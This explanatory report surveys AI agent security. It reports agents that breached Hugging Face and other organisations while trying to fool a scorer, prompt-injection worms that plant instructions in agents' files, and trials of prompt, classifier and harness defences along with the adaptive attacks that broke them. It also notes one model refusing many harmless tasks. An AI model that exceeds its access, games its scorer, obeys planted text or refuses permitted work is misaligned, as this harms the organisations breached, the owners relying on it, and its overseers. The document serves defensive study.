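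The number of attackers is harder to interpret than the number of messages. If 700 agents took part, Hugging Face recovered an average of only 25 actions from each. Many agents may have mainly discussed the attack or worked on files that others had stolen, or the recovered logs may be far from complete. The group looked enough like a single intruder to Hugging Face that the company's later timeline refers to "the agent".

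Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and nobody could have read them all in six days. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They used about $400,000 of model access, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators caught the model making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their counts are therefore more reliable than their descriptions of how agents reasoned.

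OpenAI also set the limits of the review. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The investigators give the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. They took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, apart from the gaps they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

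The review did not cover how far the agents got inside Hugging Face, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes would be enough. OpenAI's is the only public account of the last two, and the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings in it. METR wants future investigations to also trace such behaviour to its causes in training. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months.

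### Other agents that entered real systems

Like OpenAI's models, models from Anthropic and Google got into real systems. Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and a software package published by one of the models ran on 15 systems. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems, in two cases using credentials left in public code.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. One run can contain several such actions, so fewer than 19 runs may have included any. SmarterX describes this incident as separate from the Hugging Face breach. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI likewise called the incidents involving the institute and Irregular, a security company, separate.

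Guan, Blanchard and colleagues chose every target of their laboratory worm, but the organisations affected by these incidents had not agreed to take part. Developers reported several of the cases themselves, and outsiders can't tell how many others went unnoticed or unreported.

### Causes in common

Much of the damage came from exposed credentials that still worked. Cline's attacker relied on a token that the company believed it had cancelled. OpenAI's agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally published, and Gemini did the same in two of its three intrusions. None of these credentials was hard to cancel, but nobody knew that they were exposed or, in Cline's case, that the cancellation had failed.

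Poor separation between systems turned limited access into broad access. Cline's triage agent had modest permissions but shared a cache with a job that could publish software. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection but shared a service that had one. In both cases, the people who set the agents' permissions considered what the agents could do directly but overlooked what they could reach through shared systems.

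The available evidence suggests that coordination between agents was decisive only in the Hugging Face breach. One agent found the credentials, another confirmed that the malicious dataset worked, and a third was the first to run commands on a server. Any of them might have managed the whole attack alone with enough time. But Wijk and colleagues judge that in the wider effort to fool the scorer, the group achieved some results that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even if it had run for a very long time.

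Responsibility is also less clear when an agent breaks in by itself. Schneier on Security asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the main American law against hacking, and compared the breach to the Morris worm, an early internet experiment that also escaped. Robert Morris meant to release his program, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant its agents to attack Hugging Face, so a case would probably have to rest on carelessness.

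The organisations that ran the agents were slow to act on what they knew. Cline had Khan's report for 39 days before it removed the triage agent, and for 47 days before it cancelled the right token. OpenAI acted to contain its agents on 20 July, about 55 days after they were first seen on the internet around 26 May. Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after they first ran commands on its servers. Its task was easier because the attack was obvious and hit systems it was already guarding, whereas Cline and OpenAI would have had to treat their own agents as possible intruders.

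## Trials of defences in the prompt and the model

Cline's triage agent probably obeyed an instruction in a stranger's issue title. The easiest defence to add is a warning in the agent's instructions, which takes an owner a few minutes and needs no change to the software. Researchers have also tried marking outside text, training models to rank instructions by source, and screening text with a second model. All of these defences rely on a model to judge text that an attacker may have written.

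### Warnings in the agent's instructions

Zhang and colleagues tested warnings against their worm, AgentWorm. They took the wording from instructions that OpenClaw users had published, and added it to the agents' workspace files in three steps:

1. General caution tells the agent to ask before acting when in doubt, treat links as potentially hostile, and never run commands from untrusted content.
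2. The data rule adds that web pages, emails and other people's messages are data and never instructions.
3. The file rule adds that the agent must not edit its own workspace files because a message, web page or skill asks it to.

The researchers ran 180 trials with each set of warnings on four of the five models from their main experiment. The figures without warnings come from the main experiment.

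| Route | No warning | General caution | Data rule added | File rule added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 54% | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| Skill | 81% | 65% | 75% | 50% |
| Direct message | 59% | 55% | 40% | 35% |
| All routes | 65% | 55% | 53% | 37% |

The data rule is standard advice in OpenClaw security guides, but it made almost no difference once the agent already had general caution. The worm's success rate through skills rose from 65% to 75%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to how the planted text looks to the model, but each figure is based on 60 trials, so the difference of six successes could easily be chance.

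The file rule helped most, perhaps because it closely describes this particular attack. It would probably help less against an attack that steals a password without touching the workspace files. Even against AgentWorm, cutting the success rate from 65% to 37% would lower the lasting share of infected agents in the main epidemic forecast only from about 96% to 95%.

### Two rules in one file

Zhang and colleagues found one main pattern in the records of failed runs. The model read the warning and the planted instruction from the same file, gave them equal authority, and followed the more specific one. The worm's text was a numbered step to carry out at start-up, while the warning was a general prohibition.

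The harness loads the whole file as the owner's instructions, and the file doesn't record who wrote each line. A rule against obeying outsiders therefore doesn't help much once an attacker has added a line that looks like the owner's. The model can only compare the wording of that line with the rule's, and the attacker chose how the line was worded.

This explains what happens after a restart, but not how the instruction got into the file, because the warning was already there when the worm's text was still only a message, web page or skill. An agent with the file rule had to break that rule to save the instruction. The published results for this trial don't separate saving the instruction from acting on it later, so it is unclear which of the two the warnings mainly prevented.

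Few owners seem to use such specific warnings. From the two largest community collections, Zhang and colleagues scanned 393 templates for the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's persona and limits, and found no security wording in 216 (55%). The rest mostly had rules about privacy, such as not recording API keys, or about subjects to refuse.

The paper gives three different figures for how many templates protect the agent's own files: zero, fewer than five, and fewer than 2%. Such a rule is very rare by any of these figures. But a template is not a running agent, and an owner can put safety rules in other workspace files, so the 55% doesn't measure how many agents run without any warning.

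### Marking and labelling text

Another approach is to show the model which text came from outside. *A2AS* (2025) describes *spotlighting*, which combines instructions to the model with delimiters around outside text, marks inserted throughout it, or an encoding that makes it look different. *Sandwiching* repeats the owner's request after the outside text, so that the request comes last in the model's input.

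Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, labelled messages between agents with the sending agent's name, so that the next agent could distinguish them from a user's requests. Labelling alone reduced the success of their self-copying attack by only 5%. Identifying the sender doesn't stop a model from obeying a message. The same was true of AgentWorm. In the recorded run in which Alice infected Bob, Bob's reasoning named Alice as the source of the request.

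Combining defences worked much better. Labels and sandwiching together cut the attack's success rate to 16%, and labels with an instruction never to modify the user's request cut it to 3%. Labels combined with marks inside the agents' text stopped every attack.

There is reason to distrust that last result, because marks alone had also stopped every attack at first. When Lee and Tiwari then disguised the malicious text with symbols of their own, 76% of attacks succeeded. They report no similar attempt to get around the combination. They also tested only OpenAI models, with attacks written by hand, and acknowledge that automatically generated attacks might get past the labels.

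### Training and screening

Developers can also train a model to give some sources more weight than others. One method, structured queries, puts the owner's request and the outside data into separate fields and trains the model to follow only the request. The model still reads both fields in one context window, so the separation depends on training.

The ranking also works only if the harness puts text in the right field. All three frameworks that Zha and Wang examined load some saved files into the user prompt, alongside the current request. A model that has learned the ranking perfectly will therefore obey a stranger's text if the agent has saved it in one of those files.

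A classifier is a separate model that screens text and blocks whatever looks like an attack. It is easy to add because it needs no change to the agent's own model, but owners have to put it in the right place. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) points out that defences built around an agent's tools don't monitor the messages that agents send one another. Screening incoming text also comes too late to catch an instruction already in memory, which is one reason Matsuoka concludes that prompt filtering alone can't block every route of attack.

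### Attacks fitted to the defence

Most developers of these defences had tested them against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the wrong test, because a real attacker studies the defence and changes the attack. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods that could adapt to each one.

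In the researchers' search method, a language model proposes a malicious text, which they try on the defended agent. A second model scores the result from 1 to 10, and the first model uses the best attempts to write new ones, up to a limit of 800 tries. For some defences, the researchers instead trained the attacking model on its successes and failures.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks |
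|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks text by source | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | adds an optimised safety prompt | not retested | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model on attacks | not retested | 100% |
| StruQ | trains on structured queries | not retested | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on attacks | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | classifier | 15% | 90% |
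| PromptGuard | classifier | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | classifier | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | classifier | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the text disrupts a secret task | not retested | every case |
| MELON | runs the agent again without the user's request | 0% | 89% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of a model. The other ten address prompt injection. Where the table gives both figures, they come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted instructions. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the MetaSecAlign test, because MetaSecAlign is itself a model. The tests differ, so readers can't use the table to rank the defences, but it does show that a good result against fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence works.

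MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If both runs take the same action, the outside text must have caused it, so MELON raises an alarm. On Llama-3.3, the search for attack text succeeded 76% of the time without information about this check. With that information, it produced text that told any system producing a summary to ignore the malicious part. This kept the second run from taking the malicious action, and the success rate rose to 95%.

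Classifiers failed because many successful attacks looked like ordinary office rules. One was a fake company policy that required deleting a temporary file after each calendar change. A classifier strict enough to block such attacks would also block genuine rules, and some classifiers already blocked too much. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a defence, but only 39% with either the Protect AI or the PIGuard classifier.

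The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search method attempted, the search broke 69% and the participants together broke all of them. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had earlier bypassed eight defences, with success rates above 50%, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*.

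These attackers could watch how the agent responded and, for the classifiers, see the confidence score. A stranger on Moltbook wouldn't have that help, but OpenClaw is free, so an attacker can install a copy with the same model and published defence and practise on it. Against most of the defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search typically found its first successful attack within 30 tries.

Spotlighting, a prompt-based defence, cut the success of adapted attacks on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they write that prompt-based defences made agents no more robust than having no defence, although this was true for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They believe a larger attack budget would have closed the gap on GPT-5 Mini, which is plausible but untested.

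### Results for 2026 models

AI companies publish some test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, but they differ in how much they disclose about prompt injection. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave success rates for repeated attempts, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score against known attacks. Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

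| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | older Gray Swan benchmark | 1, 10, 100 | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | coding, no extra safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 1, 200 | 17.8%, 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | newer Gray Swan benchmark | 1, 15 | 0.5%, 5.5% |
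| Claude Opus 5 | newer Gray Swan benchmark | 1, 15 | 0.2%, 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | newer Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | newer Gray Swan benchmark | 1, 15 | 3.1%, 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | newer Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 43.9% |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the Opus 4.5 figures, which date from late 2025. The Opus 4.6 figures appear in VentureBeat's report on that model's February 2026 card. Most of the other figures come from the July 2026 card for Opus 5, which Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes.

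In tests, Opus 4.6 resisted every attack while coding, but when it worked in a graphical interface, attackers who could keep trying usually succeeded.

Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were tested on the same benchmark, so the large improvement between them is a fair comparison. The fall from 63% to 2.0% since Opus 4.5 is not, because the benchmark and the number of attempts both changed. TechFeed reports that the newer benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and that Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The attacks are apparently a fixed set, the kind of test that Nasr and colleagues found misleading. Anthropic also tests against attackers that adapt, and one of its earlier cards has a section on them.

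The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser test scenarios. However, if the scenarios are a fair sample, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar ones (at 95% confidence). OpenAI's results are less encouraging for agents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely worked, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

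The results of tests from outside the companies also depend on how persistent the attacker is. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model adapts to the defender's answers. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first turn, so a test that stopped there would make the defenders look almost immune. Even outside contests now often involve the developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a large public competition on indirect prompt injection with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

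In June 2026, Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) discussed a public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts to attack one AI assistant had failed. The attempts weren't a random sample of what attackers can do, so they don't show that the true success rate is below 0.05%, as the same result from a random sample would. Willison cautions that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed.

### One failure in 500

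Opus 5's single-attempt failure rate is 0.2%. Suppose n agents run Opus 5 and all read the same malicious post. If their chances of failure are independent, the probability that the post compromises at least one agent is 1 − 0.998ⁿ. This is 3% with 15 agents, and it passes 50% at 347 agents and 99% at 2,301. With 40,000 agents, at least one compromise is practically certain, and the expected number is 40,000 × 0.002 = 80. The attacker doesn't choose which agents are compromised, but some may hold valuable credentials.

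The formula overstates how much repeated attempts on a single model help an attacker, because those attempts are not independent. It predicts a success rate of 3.0% for 15 attempts on Opus 5, but the measured rate was 2.0%. For 100 attempts on Opus 4.5, it predicts 99%, but the measured rate was 63%. Attacks presumably fail in some scenarios no matter how often they are repeated.

If failures were correlated, the expected number of victims would still be 80, but they would be concentrated in a few very successful posts. An attacker could look for one of these by testing posts before publishing. The 0.2% is also an average over many attacks, and an attacker can choose one with a higher success rate.

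Nor do all agents run Opus 5, and AgentWorm succeeded far more often against models that many OpenClaw users choose.

### The defenders' case

Defenders can reply that an attack that needs more attempts takes more effort and is easier to notice. MetaSecAlign's training raised the median number of attempts before the first success from 14 for the original model to 37. In the contest, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%, but made little difference to GPT-5. Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend classifiers as a limited part of a broader defence, because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

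Training could matter even more against a worm. In the epidemic model, with five contacts and 5% cleaning per cycle, a worm dies out if fewer than about 1% of contacts infect an agent. Opus 5's rate for one attempt is below that threshold, and at its rate for 15 attempts, which is above it, the number of infected agents would grow by only about 4.5% per cycle. No one has tested AgentWorm on Opus 5, so these rates may not carry over. Still, no warning in the AgentWorm trials reduced the infection rate to anywhere near 1%.

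Defenders also combine measures. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that the model's training, detection probes and a Claude Code setting called Auto Mode together reduce the success rate of prompt injections to "~0". If one defence misses 2% of attacks and an independent second defence misses 10% of those, 0.2% get through.

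Defences that all judge the same text are unlikely to fail independently. The model can follow an injected sentence because it reads like a routine office rule, and the classifier can miss it for the same reason. Nasr and colleagues combined several filters and still broke through. Willison thinks training has made attacks much harder, but he still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

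## Trials of defences enforced outside the model

The software around a model can block its actions even when an attacker has fooled the model. For example, a harness that never runs deletion commands won't run one that an attacker has tricked the model into issuing. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, classes such controls as execution-level defences because they constrain the agent's tool calls. Their main drawback is that fixed rules apply regardless of an action's purpose, so they also block some of the owner's work.

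### Blocking commands and discarding changes

Zhang and colleagues tested two controls that OpenClaw already includes against their worm, AgentWorm. The first control restricts which commands the agent can run. The researchers considered a short list of approved read-only commands and a complete ban, and they report one result for both because every payload needed a command that neither allowed. The second control, a sandbox, ran all the agent's tools, including the one that writes files, in a temporary container that is deleted when the session ends. The researchers tested each set-up in 180 trials on four models.

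| Phase | No controls | Commands restricted | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent saves the instruction | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Agent carries out the payload after a restart | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent passes the instruction on | 76% | 70% | 0% |
| All three phases | 65% | 0% | 0% |

Command restrictions left the worm's spread almost unchanged, even though the total in the last row fell to zero. An attack counted as a success only if it completed all three phases, and in 70% of trials the agent still spread the worm without completing them all. The restrictions didn't prevent this because an agent saves the instruction with OpenClaw's file-writing tool, which doesn't use the command line, and passes it on in an ordinary message.

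Even the zero success rate for the payload may overstate how well the restriction works. One payload fetches new instructions from a server, and Zhang and colleagues write that it works with the command line switched off. In this trial, however, it fetched them with a command-line program, so the restriction blocked it. A version that used the agent's web tool would probably have succeeded.

The sandbox worked because the agent could edit only a temporary copy of its workspace file. The copy disappeared when the session ended, and the next session loaded the clean original. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the zeros to the sandbox's design and treat them as independent of how the attack is worded. An attacker would need a flaw in the sandbox, like the one OpenClaw fixed in January.

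But the researchers tested for spread by sending the agent a harmless message in a new channel, which doesn't measure everything a fooled agent can do inside a sandbox. An agent that has just read the worm's instruction still has it in its context window and could repeat it to others before the session ends. When Zha and Wang stopped agents from writing files, their own worm no longer persisted but still spread. A sandbox therefore makes an infection temporary. That would slow a worm a great deal, since every agent starts each session clean, but it may not stop one in a busy group chat.

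A sandbox also doesn't prevent theft through tools the agent is supposed to have. An agent that can read and send email from inside the sandbox can still forward the owner's email to a stranger.

### What the sandbox costs an agent that remembers

A sandbox that discards every change also discards the useful ones. The designer's agent from the first section writes notes each evening so that it can look up the next day which client has paid. A sandbox like the one in the trial would delete those notes along with the worm's instruction. Zhang and colleagues recommend that OpenClaw switch the sandbox on by default, but they didn't measure how well agents did their ordinary work in it.

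An owner could protect only the file that holds the agent's operating rules and let the agent make lasting changes to its memory files. This would stop AgentWorm as written, but not an attack that used the memory files instead, because the harness loads those into later sessions too. Zha and Wang's worm already used a list of pending tasks in this way.

### Who switches the controls on

Zhang and colleagues also searched GitHub for OpenClaw configuration files on 27 April 2026. They found 104 and kept 82 after removing duplicates and files they couldn't parse. Some were templates, some were backups of settings that people had used, and some came from active deployments.

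| Type of file | Number | Commands restricted | Sandbox on | Authentication required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All usable files | 82 | 3 | 0 | 51 |

In the backup group, 29 of the 36 owners required authentication from anyone who connected to the agent. This protects against the kind of open access to control panels that scanners found in January, but it doesn't stop AgentWorm, because the worm's instruction arrives in a channel that the agent already reads.

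The 50 backups and active deployments aren't a random sample, because their owners chose to publish them, and careful owners may be less likely to do that. If the sample were random, the share of owners who use the sandbox would probably be below about 7% (at 95% confidence). Some owners may also run all of OpenClaw in a virtual machine, which wouldn't appear in the file. That would protect the rest of the computer, but a worm could still edit the workspace files, because they would be inside the virtual machine with the agent.

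Zhang and colleagues argue that inconvenience drives owners to give up on security. Their evidence is 14 GitHub reports of problems with OpenClaw's approval system, which asks the owner before OpenClaw runs a command. One owner reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and then downgraded. Two other reports they describe are about software faults. In one, an owner who chose "Always Allow" for a harmless command unknowingly approved the program that runs all commands. In the other, a security setting had no effect.

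One owner's complaint is weak evidence of a general pattern, though the pattern is plausible. The two faults are arguably more worrying, because those owners had not given up on security and may have believed the controls were working.

### Keeping planted text from coming back

Zha and Wang propose a defence that keeps an agent's notes but tracks where they came from. Their own worm relies on an agent writing a note, later reading it and then taking a high-risk action, such as sending a message. The defence aims to break this sequence, and blocking any one step is enough to stop the worm.

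The harness labels a file as tainted if its contents came from outside, or if the agent wrote it after reading something from outside. The main rule is

tainted(f) ∧ read(f) ∧ high-risk abilities ⇒ deny,

where ∧ means "and". In other words, the harness won't load a tainted file f into the context window while the agent can take high-risk actions. An ordinary program may still check the file, as long as it returns something like an error code and not the text itself.

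Other measures deal with cases that the main rule doesn't cover:

- The agent can't edit the files that define its identity and core rules. The owner has to update them separately.
- New memories go into a holding area. A program moves a memory into long-term storage only if it fits a fixed format, comes from an allowed source and has a limited lifetime. Free-form instructions about future behaviour don't fit the format.
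- Once the agent has read untrusted text, the harness blocks its high-risk actions or asks for approval. This lasts until the context window is reset or a check outside the model clears the text.

Suppose a stranger in a group chat tells every agent to add a step to its list of pending tasks. The designer's agent reads the message and tries to obey. The harness blocks the edit because the list loads automatically, which makes changing it a high-risk action. The agent may still save the message in an ordinary notes file, but the harness labels that file as tainted. If the agent tries to open the notes during a later check, the harness blocks the read unless the agent gives up its high-risk abilities, so the agent can never both see the stranger's instruction and freely pass it on.

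Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete the sequence, however many agents and files it passes through. Their theorem assumes that:

- the harness controls every high-risk action and every read that brings a file into the agent's context;
- labels survive restarts and stay with a file even if its name changes;
- the harness can tell at the start which files are clean;
- the model can't remove labels, and everything it writes after reading untrusted text counts as tainted.

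The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions. They are much harder to satisfy on a real computer, where a command might copy a file without the harness detecting it. The proof also has the harness refuse high-risk actions outright, whereas the proposed policy lets a person approve them, and an owner who approves the wrong message completes the worm's sequence.

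The researchers tried the defence on one of their three frameworks. They report that it blocked every attack they had demonstrated and did not disrupt legitimate work. However, they don't say how many trials they ran, what share of legitimate actions the harness blocked or how much time the checks added. They also don't describe any attack designed to get around the defence.

The claim about legitimate work is hard to accept for an agent that handles email. To chase an invoice, the designer's agent has to read a client's message and reply to it. Under this policy, reading the message means the reply needs approval. The defence also lets the agent summarise untrusted text, so a stranger could still mislead the designer through a false summary.

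### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the agent's plan before any untrusted text arrives. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the agent's work between two models. A privileged model sees the owner's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted data, but has no tools.

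Suppose the designer asks her agent to send the total of the latest invoice to her accountant. The privileged model writes a program that finds the invoice, has the quarantined model extract the total, and emails it to the accountant. An instruction hidden in the invoice reaches only the quarantined model. It may make that model return the wrong total, but it can't add a step that emails the designer's passwords to someone else.

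CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and where it may go, a technique called information-flow control. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that a custom interpreter (the program that carries out the plan) checks this record before each tool call. It can block, for example, a call that would send private data to an address that came from a stranger's email.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the simulated office tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent, which would nearly triple the bill for an owner who pays by the token.

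A loss of seven percentage points seems acceptable, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li and Wen, 2026) argues that earlier tests are too simple and static. Its benchmark has 60 open-ended tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, and some of the outside text contains instructions that the agent needs to follow. *DRIFT* (2025), updated after the benchmark appeared, reports that CaMeL completed none of these tasks. *DRIFT* isn't a neutral source, because it presents a rival defence, and it also reports that all the defences did poorly. Still, the result fits CaMeL's design. If an agent has to read a repair guide to learn what to do next, a plan written before it opens the guide can't include the right steps.

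### What information-flow control misses

CaMeL's creators don't claim that it prevents attacks that consist only of text, such as a poisoned document that leads to a misleading summary. They also demonstrated two side channels, or indirect ways for information to leak. In one, the attacker triggers an error, and whether the program stops reveals something about the private data.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) describes a gap in CaMeL's tracking of private data. For example, a program might set a public value to 0, then change it to 1 only if a client is in debt. If the client isn't in debt, the program skips the change, and CaMeL never marks the public value as dependent on private data. Anyone who sees the 0 can still work out that the client has no debt. Garby concludes that neither CaMeL nor FIDES, a related system, offers a sound guarantee for the arbitrary programs that agents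 generate.

All these systems also depend on correct labels. They normally treat whatever the owner types as trusted, including any text she pastes from a stranger. Narisetty and colleagues warn that FIDES, as deployed, also treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

### When one protected agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested several protected agents working together. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The coordinator got the data from a database agent and gave the summary to a third agent to send. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

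CaMeL kept this instruction out of the first two agents' plans. But the coordinator inserted the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. That agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added an email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because one agent trusted text that another had treated as untrusted.

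Their extension, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything from a tool's output out of the instruction channel, and what travels through the data channel never reaches the receiving agent's privileged model. To test it, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each set-up.

| Model | Attacks: no CaMeL | Attacks: CaMeL in each agent | Attacks: multi-CaMeL | Tasks: no CaMeL | Tasks: CaMeL in each agent | Tasks: multi-CaMeL |
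|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 69% | 54% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 87% | 73% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% | 78% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 76% | 42% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% | 68% | 44% | 35% |

The "Attacks" columns give the share of attacks that succeeded, and the "Tasks" columns give the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed with no attack present. Fable 5's task figures are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks.

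Running CaMeL in each agent produced most of the security gain. Multi-CaMeL stopped the few attacks that still succeeded, all of which used boundary laundering. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the additional loss in performance from Multi-CaMeL as modest. That is fair for their other benchmark, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, where the loss averaged 3.2 percentage points. In the table above, it averages almost nine points, and it is 13 to 16 for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

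The models that most needed protection also lost the most usefulness. With CaMeL, GPT-4.1 completed 25% of tasks, down from 78%. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell by 21 percentage points, although no attack in this test had worked on it without CaMeL. Any security benefit for GPT-5.5 would have to come from stopping attacks that the test didn't include. The researchers acknowledge that such attacks exist, but the test can't show how much CaMeL would protect GPT-5.5 against them.

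One of their published examples suggests that even some completed tasks were less useful than they seem. The agents had to visit two people's websites and send each person feedback. With multi-CaMeL, the planted instruction failed and both people received a message. But the coordinator had written the feedback into its plan before it saw either site. The feedback praised the "clean design" of a site whose only text, apart from the planted instruction, was two short sentences.

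The researchers switched off CaMeL's policies on where data may go, so these results cover only attacks that change an agent's plan. Multi-CaMeL also requires a hierarchy in which each agent takes instructions from only one other agent. Agents on Moltbook or in a group chat have no such hierarchy.

### Would these defences survive a determined attacker?

Most tests of these defences have used fixed lists of attacks. Nasr and colleagues showed how misleading such tests were for defences inside the prompt and the model. Narisetty and colleagues make the same criticism of tests of defences outside the model, and they ran a small test of their own on one such defence, Progent.

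Progent checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. Owners can add it without changing the agent. Its creators report that it cut the success rate of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%. The checks are ordinary code, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them during a task, so an attacker can try to fool that model.

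Narisetty and colleagues tried this with text that presented the malicious action as a routine, approved step. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both to run the agent and to write the rules. Ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adapted attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time with Progent.

The adapted attack did worse than the ordinary one, so it was a weak test of the defence. The team suggests that its milder wording may have made the agent itself less likely to obey. They also tried only one kind of adapted attack, and they work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this approach. They rightly call the result a preliminary data point. An attacker might still do harm using only actions the rules already allow.

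The defence's drawbacks were clearer. Under attack, agents using it completed 27% of tasks, down from 45% without it, and needed about 15 times as many calls to the model per task.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Instead of tracking data through a program, an owner can limit which abilities an agent has at the same time. In October 2025 Meta proposed the Agents Rule of Two, a guideline under which an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these in one session:

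- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three abilities, a person should supervise the agent, or some other reliable check should be in place. The owner can also start a new session with an empty context window and a different pair of abilities.

The rule would have prevented Aonan Guan's attacks on coding agents in April 2026, because the attacks only worked on agents with all three abilities. The rule is easy to apply because the owner only needs to know what the agent can do, not how an attacker might word an instruction.

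It gives much less protection against worms. An agent with no private data can still read a stranger's message and pass it on, which is enough for a worm to spread. When Zha and Wang switched off messaging, their worm couldn't spread, but it persisted in the agent's files. Only removing the ability to send messages and write files prevented both spread and persistence, and the researchers note that agents without these abilities couldn't do their legitimate work.

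Files can also carry an attack from one session to the next. An agent might read strangers' messages in the morning and save notes, which a new session with access to the designer's bank account opens in the afternoon. Each session appears to have only two of the abilities if the owner forgets that the notes may contain a stranger's text. Elad Meged of Novee Security exploited a similar gap in OpenAI's Codex workflow, where one run left instructions that a more privileged run trusted. Codex had a sandbox with a list of protected locations, but that didn't prevent the handover. Meged told Help Net Security that owners should trace every place where an agent's output, or anything it can influence, reaches a later stage with different privileges. He wants software to check again at that point whether the content is safe to trust.

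The rule limits what a personal assistant can do on its own. The designer's agent reads strangers' email, can access her private messages and sends replies, so it has all three abilities whenever it does its main job. She would have to approve its replies or give up one of the abilities. If she approves replies out of habit, the rule gives her little protection.

### Keeping keys away from the agent

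Owners can also limit what a fooled agent can give away by handling credentials better. The evidence for this comes mostly from incidents, not from trials that compare agents with and without such protection.

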